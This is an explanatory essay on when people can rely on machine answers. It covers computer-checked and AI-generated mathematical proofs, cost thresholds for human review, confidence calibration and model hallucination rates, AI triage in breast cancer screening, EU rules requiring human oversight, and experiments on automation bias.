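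Even where interpretable models are less accurate, as their opponents often say, the right to appeal can make them the better choice. Suppose a readable rule wrongly flags 60 patients and an opaque model wrongly flags 50. If half of the 60 can point to the mistake and win an appeal, but only a tenth of the 50 can, the readable rule leaves 30 wrong flags and the opaque model leaves 45. Appeals are less useful for correcting mistakes in people's favour, though, because few people complain about those.

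A common reply is that people are opaque too. No judge can trace how their brain arrived at the sentence they impose. The philosopher Andy Clark notes that people rely on their memories without monitoring how memory works. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics ask for more transparency from machines than human decision makers could provide.

Koskinen answers that science doesn't accept a person's hidden thought processes as justification either. A chemist may get an idea in a dream, but other chemists will want to see an experiment. The justification has to be public so that others can examine it, and it doesn't need to resemble the thinking that led to the claim.

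Koskinen limits this answer to science, but it also works for courts and hospitals. A judge's written reasons may not match the judge's actual thinking, but an appeal court can test them against the law and the evidence. By that standard, an opaque model's decision could be acceptable if it came with reasons that people could similarly test, and if an official had to stand by them. The model's error rate is not such a reason, because it describes patients in general, not Kathryn.

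### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians faced a version of this question in 1976, when Appel and Haken announced their computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem. The proof was not *surveyable*, meaning that a person could not go through all of it and check every step. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) recounts that Haken, at a congress in Helsinki two years later, said the computer could print the proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

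Because nobody could survey the proof of the four-color theorem, Tymoczko concluded in 1979 that mathematics had become an empirical science. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker thought that mathematics had always been empirical in some sense, so nothing had really changed. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with people's means of checking it. In Teller's view, a proof that people can't survey is still a proof, even though they can't check it by hand.

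Burge distinguished between two kinds of aid. Memory extends a person's own reasoning, as does eyesight when the person is reading a proof, whereas a thermometer supplies a fact that reasoning alone couldn't. Burge grouped Appel and Haken's computer program with memory, but not a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has usually been right, people have good evidence for the next claim, but it is the sort of evidence they have for a weather forecast. Duede and Davey think neural networks are in much the same position as the genius. They think adding a checker helps because it does what a person checking a proof would do.

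None of this casts doubt on the four colour theorem. Tymoczko accepted that people knew it, and disputed only what sort of knowledge they had. According to Klowden and Tao, mathematicians made computer-assisted proofs easier to trust by publishing code that others could rerun, stating the computed parts as separate lemmas, and adding checks that would expose errors. Hales notes that people have since formalized the four colour theorem too.

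### Whether an unread proof leaves a theorem in doubt

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians believe a theorem only after other people have read its proof, criticised it, generalised it and used it in their own work. They argued that proofs that programs are correct would never get this treatment, because they are too long and dull for anyone to want to read. This was a good argument at the time, because a proof that nobody reads goes unchecked if people are the only checkers.

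After OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, DeMillo and Lipton applied the argument to AI in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They hold that an unreadable machine proof doesn't function as a proof. Two of their reasons, if correct, would leave the theorem itself in doubt.

One concerns definitions. According to Euler's formula, a solid with $V$ corners, $E$ edges and $F$ flat faces satisfies

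$$V - E + F = 2$$

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The same calculation gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 for a picture frame and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside. Mathematicians took about a century to settle on a definition that excluded such shapes. DeMillo and Lipton conclude that a formal proof is only as good as its definitions.

A misstated theorem can indeed pass every check. But Euler's formula is an odd example of this, because people had read and accepted an informal proof that did not cover shapes like picture frames. A formal statement that included those shapes would have been false, and a sound kernel would have rejected every attempt to prove it.

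DeMillo and Lipton also argue that anyone who accepts a paper because of its Lean code has to trust the language model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the kernel and the compiler that built the kernel. Ken Thompson made the classic version of this point in 1984, when he showed that people can't rule out tampering by inspecting a program, because someone may also have tampered with their tools.

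The list of things to trust is longer than it needs to be. The kernel tests the result, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, and a faulty translation matters only if it changes the statement. The kernel does have to be right, and kernels have had flaws, but people can check the result with several kernels on different machines. As DeMillo and Lipton fear, one false lemma in a shared library would let people "prove" anything. But once developers had corrected the flaw that let the lemma in, they could recheck the whole library by machine, which nobody can do with a century of journal articles.

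They also predicted that formal provers would always report failure on truly interesting theorems. In November 2026, several checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Taking a theorem on authority

Some mathematicians accept that computer-checked theorems are true but don't think this belief counts as knowledge. Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims Lean has verified, but that believing them on this basis is basically an appeal to authority. In his view, mathematicians gain knowledge by trying to doubt a claim and failing. In an example he borrows from the mathematician David Bessis, you can test the claim that a straight line crosses a circle at no more than two points by trying to picture a line that crosses it at three. The attempt convinces you that there isn't one. Someone who sees only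 that a checker accepted a proof hasn't had that experience.

By this standard, few mathematicians know all the theorems they use. Gamburd answers this objection by saying that a theorem a mathematician hasn't checked is like a promissory note, because anyone with the training could study the proof and be convinced. A theorem with an unreadable proof is more like an article of faith. Gamburd calls such theorems "revealed" and thinks the turning point will come when journals publish them, prizes reward them and other mathematicians build on them.

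Anyone with a large enough computer can test a formal proof with a checker they chose or wrote themselves. They can also open any of its lemmas and follow it line by line, though they can only understand the proof a little at a time this way. The comparison with faith therefore goes too far, because believers can't test a revelation.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, emphasize sharing. They value proofs because people can in principle check them without having to trust anyone. But they also want a proof to be something mathematicians can grasp, discuss and learn from, and they think the AI proofs have failed to provide this. Duede and Davey had previously argued that a checker can give people knowledge of a theorem even if nobody can read the proof. The two positions are compatible if people can know a theorem without having a proof in the fuller sense.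 De Toffoli and Duede may prefer to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people understand, but that is no reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis.

### What an unread proof leaves out

DeMillo and Lipton's third argument is that even if the checker is flawless and the statement is the right one, people learn only that the statement is true from a checked proof that nobody can read, without the techniques that they could adapt for other problems from a readable one.

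Learning only that a conjecture is true can still be very useful. People got from the Riemann hypothesis to a proof of Robin's inequality more or less by removing the words "if the conjecture is true", although DeMillo and Lipton say that nobody goes through mathematics doing this systematically.

Even so, a correct answer without understanding lacks something valuable. Gamburd quotes the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin, who compares the loss to the difference between climbing Everest and reaching the summit by air. Klowden and Tao worry about "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal test but give little insight into why the argument works or whether it would work elsewhere.

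Weatherall and Wolfson describe how Yehuda Rav, in 1999, imagined an oracle that could decide whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought it would doom mathematics, because mathematicians invent new concepts and methods while searching for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson argue that a correct proof can lack what mathematicians want from proofs, and that some incorrect proofs have been exceptionally valuable. They chose not to centre their case on whether a proof justifies belief in its theorem, so their case gives no reason to doubt a theorem whose proof several proof-checking kernels have accepted.

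Hales instead cares that mathematics is consistent and that science and civilization can rely on it. Someone who uses a theorem to design a bridge would probably agree. Reliability and understanding needn't conflict, since people can check a proof now and work out later why it works.

Terence Tao is less sure that the understanding will come later. In an October 2026 post that DeMillo and Lipton discuss, he suggested that mathematicians had put too much weight on solving problems and too little on explaining and absorbing the solutions. He also warned that machine solutions that mathematicians haven't absorbed can "contaminate" a subject by discouraging people from looking for more insightful ones.

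The evidence so far is mixed on whether people keep looking for better explanations of a result once it has been proved. Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after others first proved it. Rubinstein and others began writing readable accounts of the Riemann proof within days. But the Riemann hypothesis is one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and few people will do the same for an obscure result among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

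Understanding can also protect a theorem against later doubts. Klowden and Tao note that a proof with a clear strategy can often survive a mistake, because people can see what the faulty step was meant to do and find another way to do it. If someone found a flaw in the checkers that had accepted an unread proof, people could check it again with corrected versions. But if the proof then failed, nobody would know whether the error was a small gap or ruined the whole argument.

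### Four uses of an answer

People can avoid most of this dispute by deciding what they want the answer for.

People who act on an answer need it to be right often enough, given the harm a mistake would do, but they may not need to understand it. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers always works if a general version of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Anyone who runs the test needs the hypothesis to be true but doesn't need a proof of it. A hospital can let a well-tested model choose which scans a radiologist reads first, because the radiologist will still read the others later.

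Whether someone needs to understand an answer to build on it depends on how they will use it. A mathematician who needs only a theorem's statement, as a step in a longer argument, can rely on a sound certificate. Building on answers from a model that has an error rate is riskier, because each answer adds another chance of a mistake. A mathematician who wants to adapt a proof's method to a different problem has to understand the method, and acceptance by a proof checker's kernel shows only that the code contains one that works.

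Explaining an answer takes reasons that a person can follow. Someone who didn't produce the answer can supply them later, as long as people check them. A mathematician can compare a written explanation of a formal proof with the code step by step, but it is much harder to tell whether an explanation of an opaque model's answer describes how the model produced it or merely sounds plausible.

Justifying a decision to someone it affects can require more than perfect accuracy. Suppose a bank proves in Lean that its program applies the bank's lending rules correctly. A rejected customer can still ask why the rules count her postcode against her. The proof doesn't cover whether the rules are justified, so somebody at the bank has to defend them, listen to her objection and have the power to change the outcome. If the bank uses an opaque model instead, its staff may not even be able to tell her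 what rule was applied.

The use of an answer can also change without anyone noticing. A hospital might introduce a risk score to decide whom to call in for a check-up, where a false alarm takes up a patient's afternoon. Later, a manager might use it to decide who gets an operation. Even if the error rate hasn't changed, the hospital now owes the patients it turns away reasons they can challenge.

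## Choosing which answers a person must review

In *human review*, a person examines a machine's output and can accept, correct or reject it before it takes effect. A hospital whose model reads 50,000 scans a month would lose most of the time the model saves if a doctor rechecked every scan. Some reviews are worth that time because they catch serious mistakes. Others are required because the person affected has a right to them, however accurate the model is.

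### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being wrong, a wrong answer causes a loss $L$, and a review costs $R$ and catches a share $c$ of errors. Without a review, the expected loss is $pL$. With one, the errors that slip through still cost $p(1-c)L$, and someone has to pay for the review. Reviewing is the cheaper choice when

$$pL > p(1-c)L + R \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\,c\,L > R \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{R}{cL}$$

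If an error costs \$10,000, a review costs \$20 and reviewers catch 70% of errors, a review saves more than it costs when the chance of error is above 20/7,000, or about 0.29%. At a 1% chance of error, a review prevents an average of \$70 in losses. At 0.1%, it prevents an average of \$7, which is less than the review costs.

The error probability should be for the answer in question, or at least for answers like it. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 1,000 on difficult cases with an 8% error rate and 9,000 on easy cases with a 0.2% error rate. Reviewing only the difficult cases would cost \$20,000 and prevent \$560,000 in losses. Reviewing everything, which the overall error rate of about 1% seems to justify, would cost \$200,000 and prevent \$686,000 in losses, leaving the organization \$54,000 worse off than if it reviewed only the difficult cases.

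Reviewers also sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. If they do this to one right answer in 1,000, each review adds about \$10 in expected losses, and the threshold rises to 0.43%. If there are too few reviewers to check every answer above the threshold, they should start with the answers where the expected loss a review prevents, $p\,c\,L$, divided by the time the review takes, is largest.

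When several kernels have accepted a proof, an error in its steps is so unlikely that reviewers should spend their time on the formal statement instead.

### Irreversible harm, unknown losses and delay

$L$ depends heavily on whether people can undo a mistake. If a bank can recover 90% of the money from a mistaken \$10,000 payment, the loss is \$1,000 and the threshold is 2.9%. If the money is gone for good, the threshold is 0.29%. The bank could also review reversible payments afterwards and correct the errors it finds, but any review of an irreversible payment has to happen before the bank makes it.

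For very large losses, the threshold can be lower than any error rate that testing could establish. If an error costs \$10 million, the threshold is about one in 350,000. By the rule of three, showing that a model is that reliable would take more than a million test cases without an error. A person should therefore review every such answer unless there is stronger evidence than testing, such as a proof. An organization that a single loss would bankrupt should be even more cautious, because it can't rely on savings from other cases to cover the loss.

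Often nobody knows the loss. It is then easier to turn the rule around and ask how large the loss would have to be to justify a review:

$$L > \frac{R}{pc}$$

With a 1% chance of error, an answer is worth reviewing if a mistake would cost more than about \$2,900. People who don't know whether a mistake would cost \$20,000 or \$200,000 should therefore review the answer, because both amounts are above that threshold. If the loss is usually small but occasionally huge, they should compare the average loss with the threshold. A mistake that costs \$100 in 99 cases out of 100 and \$1 million in the other costs about \$10,100 on average.

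Waiting for a reviewer can also do harm, and the rule should count that harm. Suppose a model in an emergency department flags scans that appear to show blocked arteries in the brain. Out of 10,000 flagged scans, 500 are wrong, and the treatment kills one in 50 patients who didn't need it. Reviewers who catch 70% of the errors will spare 350 patients the treatment and save seven lives. But if the wait kills one in 1,000 of the 9,500 patients who do need treatment, nine or ten people will die. Treating patients without waiting for review would then save more lives. Better still, staff could prepare the treatment while a doctor reads the scan, so that the doctor can cancel it without delaying it.

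### Letting the model's confidence decide

Many models give a probability with each answer, and the simplest way to choose cases for review is to set a minimum. C. K. Chow analysed this method in 1970 for machines that recognize patterns. Count a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and passing a case to a person as a loss of $t$. Acting on an answer that has probability $q$ of being right costs $1-q$ on average, so the machine should pass the case on whenever

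$$q < 1 - t$$

This is *Chow's rule*. It assumes the person's decision has a fixed cost, but dividing the cost of review by the share of errors caught, as above, accounts for the errors reviewers miss. In the \$10,000 example, $t$ is 0.0029, so a person should review any answer with a confidence below 99.71%.

A model that answers some cases and passes on the rest is doing *selective prediction*. Its *coverage* is the share of cases it answers. Raising the minimum confidence usually lowers the error rate among those answers, but it also lowers coverage and makes more work for people. Suppose a hospital sorts 1,000 test scans by the model's confidence and finds 40 errors:

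| Coverage | Errors among the scans answered | Error rate | Error rate among the scans just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 of 500 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 6 of 800 | 0.75% | 1.7% |
| 95% | 20 of 950 | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| 100% | 40 of 1,000 | 4% | 40% |

A hospital that wanted an error rate below 1% might settle on 80% coverage. With a loss of \$10,000 per error, this would be a mistake. The model is wrong on 1.7% of the 300 scans between 50% and 80%, and reviewing them would cost \$6,000 and prevent \$35,000 in losses. The very low error rate on the easiest scans hides this. The hospital should compare the threshold with the last column, using a test large enough to measure it. (One error in 500 is too few to be sure that the first group belongs below 0.29%.)

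In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv showed how to use test cases to set a minimum confidence score, so that the error rate among answers above it probably stays under a target. On a well-known photo recognition test that allowed the network five guesses at each photo, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 2%, with 99.9% confidence, while the network answered almost 60% of the cases. Distribution shift can break this guarantee too.

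A confidence threshold doesn't account for whether a person would do better. Suppose a model misreads 10% of faint shadows and 4% of small fractures, while the hospital's doctors misread 15% of the shadows and 1% of the fractures. A threshold that sends doctors the model's least certain cases would send them the shadows, which they misread more often than the model does. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed *learning to defer* for this problem in 2018. Training uses the decisions people made on past cases as well as the right answers, so the model can learn to send a case to a person when the person's expected loss, including a penalty for using their time, is lower than the model's. In this example, the model would keep the shadows and send the doctors the fractures.

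Training a system to choose which answers a person must review takes many cases with a known answer and a recorded human decision, and the records go out of date when the staff change. A system that learned from doctors working alone may also be wrong about how well they will do when they can see the model's answer.

### When stated confidence is wrong

All these methods need a good estimate of each answer's chance of error. A model's confidence is *calibrated* if, for every level $q$, it is right in a share $q$ of the cases to which it gives that confidence:

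$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q$$

For example, 90% of the answers with a confidence of 90% should be right.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 99.9% confidence, but only 98% of them are right. The stated confidence implies a 0.1% chance of error, so nobody reviews them. The 20 errors cost \$200,000. Reviewing all 1,000 would have cost \$20,000 and prevented \$140,000 of that loss. Overconfidence does the most damage when stated confidence is high, because people accept those answers without review.

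Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that large neural networks tended to be overconfident, and that a simple correction removed much of this overconfidence. The correction divides the network's internal scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. That number is chosen to fit a set of cases with known answers, and dividing by it doesn't change the network's answers. A hospital can also measure the error rate at each level of confidence instead of relying on the stated probabilities. To show that answers above some level are wrong less than 0.29% of the time, it would need to check about 1,050 of them and find no errors.

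Good calibration is not enough to make a confidence score useful. A model that is right 96% of the time and reports 96% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help choose which answers to review. Calibration is also an average, so a model that reads medical scans can be calibrated overall but overconfident about children's scans, and too few of those scans will go to a doctor for review.

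### How often models guess

A language model can also pass a question to a person by answering that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often models give a wrong answer instead. The original test, which Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

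$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it didn't answer correctly. It doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are wrong, because the denominator leaves out every question the model got right.

The rates vary widely. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both at 50%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The next month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

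To decide which answers to review, people need to know what share of a model's answers are wrong, which they can calculate from the published scores. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or about 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and gave wrong answers to 50% of the questions it didn't get right. This implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus got more questions right, but about one in five of its answers was wrong, compared with about one in 14 of Carbon's (excluding partial answers for both).

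With \$10,000 at stake, either model's answers to questions this hard would need review. Those error rates don't carry over to easier questions, or to a model that can look things up. But they show that how readily a model answers is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct.

The rate can also change sharply from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the earlier version of the test. On the current version, it rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is another reason to retest a model after an update.

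### One reader or two

European breast cancer screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), tested whether an AI system could decide which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers.

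In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of examinations. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the images themselves. When the program failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination, as usual.

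| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists therefore did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They were told to recall every woman in the highest-risk 1% or so unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they often overruled the program and recalled only 39% of these women.

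Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer were missed, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group (338 of 420) and 73.8% in the other (262 of 355).

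Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced this result under the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", as there were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it. This difference could easily be chance. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support might have cut interval cancers by a third or increased them by almost a fifth. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the result only just rules out a larger one. The trial is good evidence that AI-supported screening is about as safe as screening by two readers and takes much less work, but weaker evidence that it misses fewer cancers.

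The trial also can't separate the effect of choosing who gets a second reader from the effect of the scores and marks, so a hospital that used the program only to assign readers, and hid its marks, couldn't count on finding 29% more cancers. The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, in a country that recalls few women. England began a larger trial of AI-aided screening in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

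A risk score is also much better at picking out the cancers that radiologists find than the ones they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version of Transpara used in the trial with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers. More than half of the women who later had an interval cancer would therefore have had only one reader in the Swedish system. A second reader might not have helped them, though, because some of these cancers are invisible at the time of screening.

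In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian proposal to have radiologists read only the scans that an AI rates as high risk. On 30,724 past examinations, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, that is about one missed cancer and 8,600 saved readings for every 6,200 women. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the radiologists would do with the saved time and how many of the missed cancers would still be treatable when found.

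### Medical systems that report without a clinician

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first device it had allowed to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. IDx-DR is an AI program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A clinic with no eye specialist takes the photographs, and the program either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. If the photographs aren't good enough, it gives no result.

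The FDA authorized the program only for adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of this kind of eye damage, and the clinic had to use a particular camera. It excluded patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, and those who had received laser treatment or injections in the eye. It also advised against using the program during pregnancy, when the disease can progress quickly. In a trial of 900 patients at 10 clinics, the program correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild damage and 89.5% of those without it.

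Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have more than mild damage. The program refers 175 of them and misses 25. It also refers 84 of the 800 others and clears 716. About 3.4% of the patients it clears (25 of 741) should have seen a specialist. This is much higher than 0.29%, but the consequences of an error are also different. The damage usually progresses slowly, so next year's screening offers another chance to find it, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination. Waiting a year would be more dangerous for most of the excluded patients. The program acts alone only when it clears someone, because a specialist examines everyone it refers.

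ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has the same one-sided design. It received European certification in 2022 to issue final reports on chest X-rays in which it finds no abnormality, and a radiologist reads all the others. Before ChestLink works alone, Oxipit's process includes an audit of the hospital's past X-rays and then a period in which radiologists check its reports.

### When the law requires a person

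An organization can use the rule about costs to decide what is worth reviewing. European law also requires human involvement in some cases where that rule might favour having none.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 25, 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not depend on how accurate the system is. An organization may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their own side and to contest the decision.

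Courts have looked at what people actually did in making a decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. In December that year the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank therefore can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign a decision that was in effect determined by the score.

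Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence that it is wrong. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

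Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control.

The Act originally set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Anyone responsible for a high-risk system should check which date now applies.

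### Whether the duties protect people

The cost rule is a good argument for such laws, because the organization that pays for a review often doesn't bear the loss from an error. Suppose a bank loses \$50 in profit when it wrongly rejects a customer, and the customer loses \$10,000. If the bank counts only its own loss, it should review a rejection only when the chance of error is above 57%, but the threshold falls to about 0.28% when the customer's loss is included. A bank that follows its own interests will therefore review far too few rejections unless a law or regulator intervenes.

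People who have a right to contest a decision can also supply facts that the model never had, such as who Kathryn's prescriptions were for. Requiring that someone who can stop the system stay in charge of it offers some protection against failures that testers didn't anticipate.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the opposing case. He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that requiring oversight makes matters worse, because it lets governments adopt faulty systems on the promise that somebody will catch the mistakes. When nobody does, the blame tends to fall on the employee who signed the decision instead of on those who chose or built the system. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all,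 and then show evidence that the planned oversight works.

This criticism applies most strongly to routine approval, where an employee sees hundreds of outputs a day and has little reason to doubt any one of them. It applies less to a right to appeal, because the person appealing has a reason to look for a mistake. But an appeal comes after the decision, and many people never make one.

The disagreement about routine approval depends partly on the share of errors that reviewers catch, which organizations can measure. If reviewers caught 5% of errors instead of 70%, the threshold in the \$10,000 example would rise from 0.29% to 4%. A law that required a person to review answers with a 1% chance of error would then cost \$20 per answer and prevent an average of \$5 in losses.

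## Making human review catch errors

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer reads them all and corrects 60 of the mistakes, but also changes 2% of the 9,900 right answers to wrong ones. That adds 198 new errors to the 40 that remain, for a total of 238. The review has more than doubled the error rate, even though the reviewer caught most of the original mistakes.

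Let $e$ be the model's error rate, $c$ the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects and $h$ the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. The error rate after the review is $e(1-c) + (1-e)h$, which is lower than $e$ only if

$$\frac{c}{h} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

At an error rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 99, so the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, and this reviewer is only 30 times as likely. The same person would be useful with a weaker model. If 500 of the 10,000 answers were wrong, the reviewer would fix 300 and spoil 190, leaving 390 errors. This reviewer reduces errors only when the model's error rate is above about 3.2%. If an organization keeps the same review process while buying better models, the review can therefore start to add more errors than it removes without anyone noticing.

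One fix that takes little work is to have a second person check the reviewer's changes. The reviewer changed 258 answers, and only 60 of those changes were improvements. If the second person checks only those 258 changes and judges nine in ten of them correctly, 66 errors remain instead of 238.

A reviewer needs some way to tell the model's wrong answers from its right ones, such as a fact the model never had, experience of the cases the model tends to get wrong, or a quick test of the answer. Being good at the task isn't enough. A doctor who misreads 5% of scans and always goes with their own reading turns a model's 1% error rate into 5%. The reviewer also needs enough time to check the answer and the authority to overrule the model.

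### Experiments on people working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores.

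People with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI scored higher than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better ($g$ = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so these experiments are close to what most organizations mean by review.

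The average conceals two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both ($g$ = 0.46), and when the AI was better, it fell short of the AI alone ($g$ = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
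| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The hotel figures fit this. A review is either fake or genuine, so whenever a person and the AI disagree, exactly one is right. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree about 48% of the time, and the AI is right in roughly seven of every ten disagreements. Someone who can't tell which disagreements they are right about should always side with the AI, and the participants lost four points by not doing so.

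Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI ($g$ = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Individual figures may therefore be wrong, but both results match those of the earlier analysis, which shares almost no papers with this one.

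Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this finding was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The finding suggests giving a reviewer the part that people do better, such as getting a fact from the patient, instead of asking for a second opinion on everything.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

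Automation bias is easiest to see when researchers deliberately give people wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues did this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten ratings were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

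| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. A hospital that relied on junior staff to catch a model's mistakes would catch few of them.

Language models have a similar effect on doctors, even those trained to use AI. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half of the doctors could consult error-free advice from ChatGPT. The other half could consult advice in which the researchers had planted errors on three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

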